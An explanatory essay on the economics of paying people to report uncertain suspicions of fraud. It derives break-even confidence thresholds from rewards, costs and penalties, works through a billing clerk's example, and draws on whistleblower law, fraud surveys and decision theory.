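# Paying people to report uncertain suspicions: rewards, costs and confidence thresholds

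## Reporting a suspicion: who decides, and what it costs

Governments and companies often learn of fraud and corruption from people close to it. Some authorities pay for such information, some punish people who get it wrong, and some oblige people to speak up. Economists and lawyers treat these arrangements as a problem of incentives. The *reporter* holds a suspicion and decides whether to pass it on. The *authority*, which may be an agency, a court or an office inside the company, receives reports, investigates them and perhaps pays for them. The problem is simplest when the reporter saw the crime happen, but usually the reporter saw something odd and isn't sure what it was.

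Suppose a billing clerk works for a firm that supplies wheelchairs and charges a public health programme for them. Over a few months, the clerk notices that one salesman's orders list deliveries on Sundays, when the depot is shut, and that a doctor's signature looks identical on several order forms. The salesman may be inventing patients, or a courier may work weekends and the doctor may use a stamp. The clerk puts the chance of fraud at about 10% and has to decide whether to report it.

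If the suspicion is right, the clerk may collect a reward and will have helped to stop a real wrong, which some people value highly. Reporting can also protect the clerk, who processed those invoices. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They concluded that for many employees who exposed a fraud, the more important benefit was avoiding legal liability for their own involvement.

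The clerk has to weigh this against evenings spent copying documents, a lawyer's fee, and colleagues who stop coming to lunch. In *Of Snitches and Riches*, an economic model of how large rewards should be, Givati counts ostracism, poorer job prospects and damage to health among the personal costs. He adds that these vary from person to person: a young employee at a start-up has more career left to lose than a car worker about to retire. If the clerk's total cost is $10,000 and no other considerations matter, the reward would have to be about $100,000 to make reporting a 10% suspicion worthwhile.

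People surveyed about reporting rank other concerns above money. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) drew on a survey of more than 40,000 federal employees, who rated saving lives above any reward or punishment for themselves, though survey answers may overstate what people would risk. They also cared more about whether their agency would act on a report than about unpleasant consequences. In a survey of 1,000 US employees on workplace misconduct of all kinds, reported by Consulting Magazine (2026), one in four had kept quiet about something they witnessed or experienced. The most common reason was that reporting wouldn't make a difference, at 56%, ahead of fear of retaliation at 36%. That reason makes sense even for someone who cares only about the wrong itself, because the clerk pays the $10,000 whatever happens, but the report does good only if somebody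 acts on it.

### Why it falls to the clerk

Auditors and regulators sometimes find a fraud without an employee having to decide whether to report it. But employees brought 17% of the frauds in the 2009 study to light, about as many as auditors (10%) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator (7%), combined. Dyck and colleagues attribute this to the effort it takes to find out. Employees come across the relevant facts while doing their jobs, whereas a regulator, or an investor betting that the share price will fall, has to search for them. Access to inside information made a given kind of actor 15 percentage points more likely to detect the fraud.

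That effect vanished when the researchers weighted the frauds by size, and they took this as a sign that the effort of investigating deters outsiders only from the smaller cases. This seems right, and the wheelchair case is one of the smaller ones. A journalist will spend months on a fraud like Enron because the story can make a career, but nobody will spend months on one salesman's Sunday deliveries. The 17% is also probably too low, because when an employee had secretly tipped off a journalist, the researchers credited the journalist with the discovery.

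*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers frauds closer in size to the clerk's case. ACFE members described 2,402 cases they had investigated, with a median loss of $104,000 and a typical duration of a year before anyone noticed. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, and internal audit, the next most common source, uncovered 15%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, so "insider" here has to include people outside the company, such as a customer billed for a wheelchair that never came, who knows something the clerk doesn't.

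These are all frauds that somebody found. Lockhart (2024) points out in *The Inside Track*, a study of reward programmes, that the reports insiders never make are even harder to measure.

### What 10% means

An insider sees more than an outsider, but not everything. A clerk, for example, might have the invoices but never have met the patients. Fraud also requires intent, and a false date looks the same on paper whether someone typed it carelessly or on purpose. It may be unclear even in hindsight whether fraud occurred. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) calls all its cases "alleged" because only a court can establish intent, and the companies settled before any verdict.

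Doubt of this kind probably keeps many people quiet. When Eurobarometer's *Citizen's Attitudes towards Corruption in the EU in 2024* (2024) asked people for the main reasons why someone might not report corruption, the most common answer, chosen by 43%, was the difficulty of proving anything. Most respondents were guessing about other people, since few had encountered corruption themselves. The Anti-Corruption Portal's *Eurobarometer 2026* (2026), which summarises the latest round, reports that 5% of EU citizens had experienced or witnessed a case in the past year, and that 21% of those had reported it. Difficulty of proof also differs slightly from doubt, since someone who paid a bribe in cash can be certain that it happened but have no evidence.

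The reporter's *confidence* is the probability they assign to the suspicion being true, whether or not anyone could prove it. A person is *calibrated* if those probabilities match how often their suspicions turn out to be true. For example, if a calibrated clerk assigns 10% to each of many suspicions, about one in ten will be true. A calibrated clerk who reports at 10% will therefore usually be wrong, and one wrong report is no evidence of bad judgement. Judging someone's calibration takes many cases with known outcomes. Weather forecasters get these because they soon see whether it rained. A clerk may have two such suspicions in a working life and never hear how the first one ended, so there is little reason to expect clerks to be well calibrated, and they have hardly any way to improve.

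Much of the difficulty lies in the *base rate*, which is how common the wrongdoing is before anyone looks at the particular evidence. Suppose one salesman in a hundred at such firms invents orders, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 99 before the clerk notices anything. If Sunday dates and matching signatures are eleven times as common among crooked salesmen as among honest ones, multiplying gives odds of 11 to 99, or 1 to 9, which is the clerk's 10%. If one salesman in *ten* were crooked, the same invoices would give odds of 11 to 9, a probability of 55%. A clerk who judged the evidence perfectly could still badly misjudge the probability of fraud by having the wrong idea of how common it is.

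Published figures can make a red flag seem more damning than it is. ACFE states that 84% of fraudsters displayed at least one behavioural red flag, but its survey covers only fraudsters, so it doesn't measure how many honest people display one too. If 20% of honest people do, and a firm of 1,000 has ten fraudsters, about eight of the ten would show a flag, and so would 198 of the other 990. Only about 4% of the people with a red flag would then be fraudsters.

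Good base rates for fraud are rare because undetected frauds go uncounted. In the 2023 study, Dyck and colleagues estimated one using the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal. Andersen's former clients came under intense scrutiny, and more of their existing frauds surfaced than at comparable companies. From this difference, the researchers estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They divided the share of companies caught by that third, and estimated that 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a range of 7% to 14%. The estimate is cautious because even the scrutiny of Andersen's clients must have missed some frauds.

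The clerk can't use that 10% to judge an invoice, even though it happens to be the same number. It is the share of companies that misled investors around the turn of the millennium, and a company with one fraud can also have ten thousand strange-looking invoices with ordinary explanations.

### Being wrong, and being right at a price

Whether or not a suspicion proves correct, the person who reports it has the same legal bill and may be shunned just as much by colleagues. Being right can even make things worse, because the people exposed have a reason to retaliate. Lockhart describes the case of Antoine Deltour, an auditor who revealed large-scale corporate tax avoidance in Luxembourg. The European Parliament gave him a prize in 2015, but a Luxembourg court convicted him the next year of disclosing secret documents, and an appeal court didn't quash the conviction until 2018. Pav Gill exposed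 the accounting fraud at the payments company Wirecard, whose executives harassed him and his family after he left. Most of the named employees in the 2009 study also alleged that they had lost their jobs or had their duties changed.

Other losses occur only if the report proves false, such as an apology, a defamation suit, a reputation as the office crank, or a fine if the law provides one. These losses are most likely to fall on people who are unsure. At 10% confidence, the clerk has a 90% chance of suffering them, compared with 10% for a colleague who is 90% sure. A flat cost of $10,000 is the same for both.

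False reports are also either *mistaken* or *fabricated*. A reporter makes a mistaken report in good faith, like the clerk's if the courier really does work Sundays, but knows that a fabricated report is false. An authority may struggle to tell the two apart because they differ in what the reporter believed, and the investigator sees only an accusation that wasn't confirmed. If people are calibrated, a system that welcomes 10% suspicions will get nine mistaken reports for every correct one at that level of confidence. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board accepts some mistaken reports when it urges agencies to want to hear any "reasonable suspicion" without demanding absolute proof, but it is hard to say how weak a suspicion can be and still count as reasonable.

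The designer of a reporting system can influence whether people report in several ways. A reward increases the benefit of a correct report. A penalty makes a wrong report worse for the reporter, and can apply to all false reports or only to fabricated ones. A deposit has a similar effect, since the reporter hands over money with the report and gets it back if the report holds up. Protection, such as the 1978 US ban on punishing federal employees who disclose wrongdoing, is meant to reduce the harm reporters can face whether they are right or wrong. A duty to report makes staying silent riskier, at least where someone enforces it. US federal employees have such a duty for waste, fraud, abuse and corruption.

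### Paying informers, from Kent to Wall Street

Rewards are among the oldest of these tools. In 695 King Wihtred of Kent promised half the fine to anyone who informed on a freeman for working on the Sabbath. This is the earliest example in the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* (2013), a history and legal guide written for the US Congress. In a qui tam suit, a private person sues on the state's behalf and keeps a share of the proceeds. Laws allowing this were common in England by the sixteenth century, and some people made a living from them. These informers dug up forgotten statutes and threatened to sue unless the victim paid them off. Often they didn't need to invent anything, because the accusation could be true even though the law was obsolete. Londoners beat informers in the street often enough that in 1566 Elizabeth I threatened the attackers with three months in prison.

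The United States adopted the device, and its most important version dates from the Civil War. By the Justice Department's account, contractors were selling the Union Army sick mules and faulty rifles. The False Claims Act of 1863 let anyone sue them in the government's name and keep half of what the suit recovered. The bill's sponsor, Senator Howard, wanted to tempt conspirators into betraying one another, and called it "setting a rogue to catch a rogue". By 1942 the Attorney General was asking Congress to repeal the provision, because people were copying the government's indictments and using them to sue. Congress kept it in 1943 but cut the share to at most a quarter, and barred suits based on information the government already had.

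Fraud by defence contractors brought the law back to life in 1986. Congress raised the maximum share to 30%, let the government recover three times its losses instead of twice, and gave employees a right to sue over retaliation. A House committee reasoned that an employee may be the only person able to bring the information forward, and may not do it if the price is the job. Recoveries under the act since then exceed $85 billion, according to Whistleblower Network News, though that total includes cases that the government started itself. Dyck and colleagues offer a better hint that the money matters. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills and the act therefore often applies, and 14% elsewhere. Healthcare may differ in ways that the researchers' controls missed, but the gap is large. (The clerk's employer bills a public health programme,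 so in the United States this is the law that would apply.)

Until 2006 the US tax agency paid informants at its own discretion, and never more than 15% of what it collected. Congress then made payment compulsory, at 15% to 30%, and gave informants a right of appeal. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress required the Securities and Exchange Commission to pay 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects to people whose original information leads to a successful case. Givati criticises the rules for setting individual awards under both programmes for ignoring factors that should matter according to his model, including what reporting costs the person and how likely a true report is to succeed.

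Many countries considered rewarding whistleblowers as the United States does and declined. Australian parliamentary inquiries rejected rewards three times before one recommended them in 2017, and the government had still not acted when Lockhart wrote. The European Commission left them out of its 2018 whistleblowing package. Britain's two main financial regulators strongly opposed them in 2014. They doubted the quality of the information that rewards would bring in, worried that traders would entrap one another to collect, and objected that only a few whistleblowers would receive any money.

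## The break-even confidence and the reward-to-cost ratio

The British regulators worried that rewards would bring in poor information. How weak a suspicion people will report depends mostly on the size of the reward relative to the cost of reporting, and this relation is simple enough to work out by hand.

The break-even confidence depends on four quantities: the reporter's confidence p, the reward R for a correct report, the penalty F for a false one, and the cost C of reporting, which the reporter bears whether or not the report is correct. The calculation assumes that every correct report earns the reward and that the reporter is *risk-neutral*, meaning they value a 10% chance of $100,000 as much as a certain $10,000. Real programmes leave many correct reports unpaid and most people dislike gambles, so real thresholds will be higher than those calculated here.

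Reporting brings in R with probability p, loses F with probability 1 − p, and loses C every time:

value of reporting = pR − (1 − p)F − C

Silence is worth 0. The *break-even confidence*, p*, is the confidence at which reporting is worth 0 too. Collecting the terms in p gives p(R + F) = C + F at that point, and so

p* = (C + F) / (R + F)

A person gains on average by reporting if their confidence is above p*, and loses on average if it is below. Reporting costs the wheelchair clerk $10,000 and carries no penalty, so a reward of $100,000 gives a break-even confidence of 10%. At 15% confidence the clerk gains $5,000 on average by reporting, and at 5% loses $5,000.

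With no penalty, the formula simplifies to C/R, so p* is the inverse of the *reward-to-cost ratio*, R/C. A reward of ten times the cost gives a threshold of 10%, whether the cost is $50 or $50,000. The reward has to exceed the cost. If the two are equal, even a reporter who is certain only breaks even, so p* is 100% whatever the penalty.

### Choosing the reward

An authority works in the other direction. It has a *target threshold*, the confidence from which it wants people to report, and needs to know what reward will produce it. Solving the same equation for R gives

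R = (C + F) / p* − F

A temp whose contract with the wheelchair firm ends this month has no career there to lose, and reporting costs $1,000, mostly for an afternoon with a lawyer. For a 10% threshold, the reward has to be $10,000 if wrong reports go unpunished. If a wrong report costs the temp another $500, the reward has to be 1,500/0.1 − 500, or $14,500. At 10% confidence, the temp then breaks even, because the expected reward of $1,450 equals the expected penalty of $450 plus the $1,000 cost of reporting.

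| Target threshold | Reward as a multiple of cost, no penalty | Reward if C = $1,000, no penalty | Reward if C = $1,000, penalty $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | $20,000 | $29,500 |
| 10% | 10 | $10,000 | $14,500 |
| 25% | 4 | $4,000 | $5,500 |
| 50% | 2 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| 75% | 1.33 | $1,333 | $1,500 |

Weaker suspicions require larger rewards. With no penalty for wrong reports, lowering the threshold from 50% to 25% raises the required reward by $2,000, and lowering it from 10% to 5% raises it by $10,000. Penalties also raise the reward more at low thresholds. Each dollar of penalty adds one dollar to the reward at a 50% threshold and nine dollars at 10%, because a reporter who is 10% confident is wrong nine times for every time they are right.

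The formula can also account for harm that depends on the outcome. The extra retaliation that a correct report can provoke is subtracted from R. If proving the fraud would bring the clerk another $20,000 worth of harassment, a $100,000 reward is equivalent to one of $80,000, and the threshold rises to 12.5%. The value a clerk places on stopping a real fraud is added to R.

### Farmers and gritting crews

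Meteorologists have long used this rule. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces it to a 1922 paper by Ångström on weather warnings. A farmer can pay C to protect a crop, or do nothing and risk losing L in bad weather. A farmer who cares only about average expense should protect the crop when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits Thompson and Brier with showing in 1955 that this rule gives the best results over many decisions. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, use the clerk's ratio as their example. If precautions cost a tenth of the loss, the user should act when the forecast probability exceeds 0.1.

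The farmer pays to avoid a loss and the clerk pays for a chance of a reward, but the arithmetic is the same because it depends only on the difference between acting and not acting. If nothing is wrong, acting leaves either of them worse off by C. If something is wrong, acting leaves the farmer better off by L − C and the clerk better off by R − C. Richardson also gives a general version with a separate expense for each of the four combinations of action and outcome. Putting in the reporter's outcomes, including the penalty F, gives a break-even confidence of (C + F)/(R + F).

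Risk aversion affects the two decisions differently. Protecting the crop is the farmer's safe option, so a cautious farmer protects at a lower probability than C/L. Reporting is the clerk's risky option, so a cautious clerk needs more than the break-even confidence before reporting.

The ratios that researchers have measured are low. Richardson lists 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A crew that sends out its lorries on a 13% chance of ice will usually find none, but this is sensible because gritting a dry road costs little compared with a crash. A clerk who reports at 10% is in a similar position, except that a mistaken report can harm the person reported.

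Carter also noted that a forecaster who gives a yes-or-no forecast, naming whichever outcome is likelier, in effect assumes that every user has a cost-loss ratio of 0.5. A company that tells its staff to report misconduct when they think it *probably* happened makes the same assumption, and staff who follow the instruction won't report a 30% suspicion, however large the reward.

### The same rule in odds

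Writing the rule in odds makes it easier to connect to evidence. Reporting pays when p(R − C) is greater than (1 − p)(C + F), or

p / (1 − p) > (C + F) / (R − C)

The right side is what the reporter loses by being wrong divided by what they gain by being right. For the clerk, that is $10,000 over $90,000, or odds of 1 to 9, which again means a confidence of 10%.

The clerk started from odds of 1 to 99 that the salesman was crooked. With a $100,000 reward, reporting breaks even if the evidence multiplies those odds by eleven, as the odd invoices did. With $200,000, the required odds fall to 1 to 19, and a factor of about five is enough. If one salesman in ten were crooked, the odds would be 1 to 9 before the clerk had looked at any invoices. At $200,000 it would then pay to report a salesman picked at random, because the threshold would be below the base rate, though an authority would presumably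 throw such a report out.

Psychologists have a version of this in *signal detection theory*, which dates from the 1950s and describes how an observer decides whether a faint sound or light was really there. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* starts from a *payoff matrix*, which lists the value of each answer when the signal is present and when it is absent. An observer who maximises expected gain says "yes" when the odds of a signal exceed the advantage of being right over being wrong when there is no signal, divided by the same advantage when there is one. For a reporter, this ratio is (C + F)/(R − C).

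People seem to manage this reasonably well in simple laboratory tasks. Tanner and Swets (1954), in *The human use of information*, ran two experiments and concluded that observers tend toward the behaviour that maximises expected gain, though Tanner (1961), in *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data*, thought few of his colleagues would expect anyone to weigh the evidence perfectly. Rare signals make the task harder. Landy's example is the airport baggage screener, for whom a miss could be catastrophic and a false alarm only annoys a passenger. The payoffs favour stopping a bag on slight evidence, but bombs are so rare that a bag stopped on slight evidence almost never contains one. Landy cites experiments from 2007 as evidence that people choose their criterion badly when signals appear far more or far less than half the time. The clerk faces the same problem as the screener,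 but without thousands of bags to practise on.

In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017) give the odds form for an employee who can file a case against a firm. The employee files when the odds of success exceed (f + P)/(R − P), where f is the sanction for a false claim and P is the harm from the firm's retaliation. P plays the same role as C in the reporter's rule. They use this condition to distinguish programmes in which employees always file, never file, or file only against guilty firms.

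Their employee saw what the firm did, so the employee knows whether it broke the law and is unsure only whether the court will rule correctly, while the clerk is unsure about both.

Their results show how much difference C makes. Without retaliation, only the ratio of sanction to reward matters, so a $1 million reward with a $100,000 sanction has the same threshold as a $10 reward with a $1 sanction. With retaliation, nobody files unless the reward is sufficiently larger than P. Buccirossi and colleagues suggest R = f + 2P, which makes the required odds 1 to 1, a 50% threshold. For the temp, with a $500 penalty and a cost of $1,000, that reward is $2,500.

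### How hard the incentive pushes

Many pairs of reward and penalty give the same threshold, but they don't push the reporter equally hard. Subtracting the break-even condition from the value of reporting leaves

gain from reporting at confidence p = (p − p*)(R + F)

The sum R + F is the *force* of the incentive. It sets how much each percentage point above or below the threshold is worth to the reporter. Here are three schemes for the temp, all with a cost of $1,000 and a threshold of 10%:

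| Penalty | Reward | Gain at 5% | Gain at 12% | Gain at 20% | Gain at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10,000 | −$500 | $200 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| $500 | $14,500 | −$750 | $300 | $1,500 | $6,000 |
| $4,000 | $46,000 | −$2,500 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |

Close to the threshold, the money hardly matters. When there is no penalty, a temp who is 12% confident gives up only $200 by keeping quiet, and anything the designer left out of C, such as an awkward conversation with a friend in the sales department, can outweigh that. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, a 1973 technical report, found a similar problem with schemes that pay people in laboratories for accurate probability estimates. The peak of the payoff is "inevitably quite flat", so being slightly off costs the person almost nothing. A 10% threshold is therefore better thought of as a range than an exact cutoff. People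 have a clear reason to stay quiet at 3% confidence and to speak at 40%, but in between, other considerations decide.

A stronger incentive would make the threshold sharper, but raising the reward alone can't provide it. The incentive's strength is R + F, which equals (C + F)/p* at the threshold. With the target p* and the cost C fixed, the authority can strengthen the incentive only by raising the penalty F, and it must then raise the reward R as well. In the table, making the incentive five times as strong raises the reward from $10,000 to $46,000.

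A stronger incentive also makes bad judgement more expensive. Suppose the temp believes the chance of fraud is 20%, when someone with the same evidence and better base rates would put it at 2%. Reporting then loses the temp an average of $800 in the scheme with no penalty and $4,000 in the scheme with the largest penalty. The larger loss might be useful if it made people think harder before accusing anybody, but it's unclear how that would help much, because employees rarely learn whether their suspicions were right.

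### One reward, many thresholds

This assumes that the authority knows C. Suppose it believes reporting costs $1,000 and offers $10,000 to get a 10% threshold. If the cost is really $2,500, people report only if they are at least 25% confident. If it is $5,000, the threshold is 50%, and if it is $10,000 or more, they stay silent even when they are certain. If the cost is only $400, the threshold falls to 4%.

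With no penalty, an error in the estimated cost produces the same proportional error in the threshold. Underestimates are probably more common, since a designer can look up what lawyers charge but not the value of a promotion the reporter never got. The threshold is less sensitive to these errors when the sum of the reward and the penalty, R + F, is larger. An extra $1,000 of cost raises the threshold by 1,000/(R + F), which is ten percentage points when the reward is $10,000 and there is no penalty, and two points in the scheme with the $4,000 penalty and the $46,000 reward. A true cost of $5,000 would put the threshold at 50% in the first scheme and 18% in the second. Penalties also cause problems, so this benefit doesn't justify adopting them by itself.

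Reporting costs differ between people, so a single reward produces different confidence thresholds even if the designer knows the average cost exactly. With a reward of $100,000 and no penalty at the wheelchair firm, the temp reports at 1% confidence or above and the clerk at 10%. A sales manager who expects to lose $60,000 in future earnings reports only from 60%. The finance director, who would lose $150,000, never reports.

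Richardson makes this point about weather forecasts, where no single probability threshold suits every user and choosing a suitable one requires knowing that user's costs. Forecasters can publish the probability and let each user apply their own ratio. A reporting authority can't leave the threshold to each person, because it wants everyone to report at about the same confidence, but people apply their own ratios anyway. The reward therefore draws weak suspicions from people with little to lose and fails to draw strong ones from people with a lot to lose. That is a problem if senior people, who have more to lose, also tend to see more of the evidence, as seems likely in accounting fraud at least.

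When the reward is a share of the money recovered, the threshold also depends on the size of the fraud. Suppose the salesman stole $104,000, the median loss in the fraud examiners' survey, and the government recovered three times that and paid the clerk a fifth of the recovery. The reward would be $62,400 and the clerk's threshold 16%. For a fraud ten times as large, the threshold would be 1.6%, even if the evidence were the same and colleagues shunned the clerk just as much.

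### Raising the reward or lowering the cost

With no penalty, doubling R or halving C halves the threshold. If the clerk's cost is $10,000 and the reward is $50,000, the threshold is 20%. The authority can lower it to 10% by raising the reward to $100,000, or by cutting the clerk's cost to $5,000 through anonymity or legal protection.

Each dollar off the cost of reporting reduces the reward needed by 1/p* dollars, which is ten dollars at a 10% threshold but only two at 50%. Protection is therefore more useful relative to rewards when the authority wants weak suspicions. Here, $5,000 of protection lowers the threshold as much as another $50,000 in reward. The extra reward costs the authority less than $50,000 on average, because it pays only when the report proves right. For a calibrated clerk at 10% confidence, the average cost is $5,000, the same as the protection is worth to the clerk.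 For a colleague who is 90% sure, it is $45,000, and that colleague would have reported for the original $50,000 anyway.

Protection also changes who reports. Suppose reporting costs the temp, the clerk, the sales manager and the finance director $1,000 each in time and legal fees, and the rest of their cost comes from retaliation. The authority could double a $100,000 reward, or it could introduce anonymity good enough to halve the cost of retaliation.

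| Reporter | Cost | Threshold at $100,000 | Reward doubled | Retaliation halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temp | $1,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Clerk | $10,000 | 10% | 5% | 5.5% |
| Sales manager | $60,000 | 60% | 30% | 30.5% |
| Finance director | $150,000 | never reports | 75% | 75.5% |

Doubling the reward and offering anonymity have almost the same effect on the people with the most to lose. But doubling the reward also makes it worthwhile for the temp to report a suspicion with a one in two hundred chance of being right, which the authority presumably didn't want. Anonymity doesn't change the temp's break-even confidence, because the temp had no retaliation to fear.

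How far an authority can really cut C is another matter. Anonymity is worth little to a clerk who is the only person processing those invoices, since the salesman can guess. Buccirossi and colleagues argue that legal protection is always incomplete, because a court can't easily see a delayed promotion or an industry that quietly stops making job offers. They treat P as a measure of how much protection is missing, and in their formula better protection lowers the odds at which an employee will file. (A summary table in the 2017 working paper has this effect the wrong way round. A smaller P shrinks the top of the fraction and enlarges the bottom, so the ratio can only fall.)

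An authority that makes reporting very cheap has to lower the reward too, or accept a much lower confidence threshold. If filling in an online form takes $50 worth of someone's time and the reward is still $10,000, the threshold falls to 0.5%. Keeping it at 10% means cutting the reward to $500, and then a person who is 50% sure of a fraud gains only $200 on average by reporting it. An authority that relies only on a reward therefore can't combine cheap reporting, a 10% threshold and a strong incentive to report.

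## Which confidence threshold to choose

An authority can produce almost any threshold by adjusting the reward, so it has to choose one. The 10% used so far is an assumption. The right threshold depends on what the authority gains and loses by investigating a report.

Let B be the benefit of exposing a real violation, which includes the losses it stops and the frauds that other people don't attempt because this one came to light. K is the cost of looking into a report, mostly investigators' time, and the authority pays it whether or not the report is right. H is the harm to an innocent person under investigation, such as an honest salesman whose firm suspends him for two months while his customers go elsewhere. A report with a probability p of being right is worth

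value of a report = pB − (1 − p)H − K

and this is above zero when

p > (K + H) / (B + H)

The authority's break-even confidence, (K + H)/(B + H), has the same form as the reporter's, (C + F)/(R + F), with K in place of the reporter's cost C, H in place of the penalty F for a wrong report, and B in place of the reward R. A scheme is *aligned* when the two fractions are equal, because people then gain by sending exactly the reports that the authority gains by receiving.

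Suppose it costs $20,000 to investigate a report, an investigation does $30,000 of harm to an innocent person, and exposing a real violation is worth $470,000. The threshold is then ($20,000 + $30,000) / ($470,000 + $30,000), or 10%. Reporting costs the wheelchair clerk $10,000, so a reward of $100,000 with no penalty makes the clerk's break-even confidence 10% too, and the scheme is aligned. This assumes that the clerk is calibrated. If suspicions held with 20% confidence are true only 10% of the time, the authority should aim for a break-even confidence of 20%, which means halving the reward.

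The formula leaves out the reward because it only moves money from one party to another. An authority that cares about its own budget would subtract the reward from B, so a $100,000 reward would raise its threshold to 12.5%. The clerk's $10,000 is a loss, not a transfer, so an authority that counts it adds it to K, which gives a threshold of 12%.

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. In the version in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where benefit is the net gain from treating a sick patient and harm is the net loss from treating a healthy one. This is the odds rule written as a probability.

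Courts choose their thresholds differently. In an ordinary US civil case, the plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely than not to be true. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) argues that much of the appeal of 50% is that it is an obvious number, the only others being 0% and 100%. He compares this to doctors deciding on surgery by asking whether the patient is more likely than not to be ill, without considering how much the operation could help a sick person or harm a healthy one. With the costs above, a 50% threshold for reports would be right only if exposing a violation were worth $70,000.

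### A thousand suspicions

Suppose employees at the firms an authority oversees hold 1,000 suspicions in a year. They hold 800 at 2% confidence, 150 at 15% and 50 at 60%. If their confidence is calibrated, about 68.5 are true: 16 of the weakest, 22.5 of the middle group and 30 of the strongest. The table compares three thresholds, assuming the authority investigates every report.

| Threshold | Reports | Share true | Share of violations caught | Innocent people investigated | Net value |
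|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 60% | 44% | 20 | $12.5 million |
| 10% | 200 | 26% | 77% | about 148 | $16.25 million |
| 1% | 1,000 | 7% | 100% | about 932 | −$15.75 million |

A 10% threshold leaves the office better off than 50% or 1%, judged by the value of the extra reports that a lower threshold brings in. Going from 50% to 10% adds 150 reports worth $25,000 each on average, although most of them are wrong. Going from 10% to 1% adds 800 reports that lose $40,000 each, and the authority has to investigate 784 innocent people to catch 16 more violations. The office would choose the wrong threshold if it judged itself by the share of its reports that proved true, which favors 50%, or by the number of violations it caught, which favors 1%.

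The exact threshold matters less than this might suggest. Any threshold above 2% and up to 15% would produce the same 200 reports, and even if real suspicions were spread more evenly, including or excluding those close to the threshold would make little difference. Setting the threshold too low is the more expensive mistake, because it lets in the many weak suspicions. A 1% threshold costs $32 million compared with the best choice, while a 50% threshold costs $3.75 million. An authority that is unsure of its figures should probably err on the high side, if weak suspicions are much more common than strong ones.

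The table also treats the 1,000 suspicions as fixed, but they would change with the threshold. Kaplow, who asks how much evidence a court should need to hold someone liable, bases his analysis on how people respond to the standard they expect. A low threshold deters some harmful acts, but it also *chills* innocent conduct. If a Sunday delivery were enough to bring in investigators, honest salesmen would stop making Sunday deliveries, and some patients would wait longer for a wheelchair. Deterrence belongs in B and chilling in H, but both are hard to quantify.

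### Severity, staff and a cheap first look

More serious violations justify a lower threshold if the other figures stay the same. If exposing one is worth $4.7 million, the threshold falls to 1.1%, and the 2% suspicions that lost $40,000 each now gain about $45,000 each. But an accusation of a more serious crime probably also does more harm to an innocent person. If H also rises tenfold, the threshold is 6.4%. If K does as well, the threshold returns to 10% because, as Kaplow points out, multiplying the consequences on both sides by the same factor doesn't change which side is larger.

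Rewards that are a share of the money recovered have the advantage of lowering the reporter's threshold as the fraud grows. But they lower the threshold too far if bigger cases also cost more to investigate and do more harm to innocent people.

Limited staff raise the threshold. If investigators can handle only 100 cases a year, they do best by taking all 50 of the strongest reports and 50 of those at 15%. Each case then displaces another worth $25,000, which raises the real cost of looking into a report from $20,000 to $45,000 and the threshold to 15%. If they can handle only 40 cases, each one displaces a report worth $250,000, and the threshold is 60%.

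This assumes that the office can tell strong reports from weak ones. If it can't, and picks 100 of the 200 reports at random, it gains about $8.1 million. It would gain $12.5 million by asking only for reports above 50% confidence, even though it would receive only 50 and leave half its capacity idle.

Sorting the reports first can greatly change which threshold is best. Doctors often test patients before treating them, and in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two probabilities of disease for deciding when to do so. Below the "testing" threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing, and between the two, the doctor should test first.

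An authority could run a similar test by discreetly checking whether the courier firm works on Sundays. Suppose this check costs $1,000, harms nobody, clears 90% of innocent people and wrongly clears 5% of guilty people. The authority should then check any report above about 1.4% confidence, and go straight to a full investigation above about 65%. If it checks all 1,000 suspicions, it has to fully investigate about 158 people, compared with 200 at the 10% threshold. It catches 95% of the violations instead of 77%, and the net value rises from $16.25 million to about $23.6 million.

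So a report can be justified at far lower confidence than an investigation. How much lower depends on how good the check is, and few offices are likely to have one this good. The gain from each report made at 2% confidence is also only $2,650, which is less than the clerk's cost of reporting. A suspicion that weak is worth passing on for someone who can report in ten minutes without fear of retaliation, but not for the clerk.

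US child protection agencies work roughly this way. They receive about 4 million referrals a year, according to Child Trends' *Mandated Reporting Policies Do Not Promote More Accurate Reporting of Suspected Neglect* (2024). About 2 million pass an initial screening, and investigators substantiate about 600,000, which is 15% of all referrals and 30% of those that passed. The share of reports that are true is uncertain, because investigators may not substantiate a true report if the evidence is thin. Child Trends also says that investigations drain an already stretched system, so staff are limited here too.

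### What people take "reasonable suspicion" to mean

Laws and company policies rarely state a threshold as a number. They use phrases like "reasonable suspicion" and "reasonable belief", which the reporter has to interpret. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, recommends protecting anyone who reasonably believes what they disclose, meaning that a person of similar expertise in the same circumstances would believe it too. Under this standard, the clerk can consider what such a person would believe, but still doesn't know whether 10% confidence is enough.

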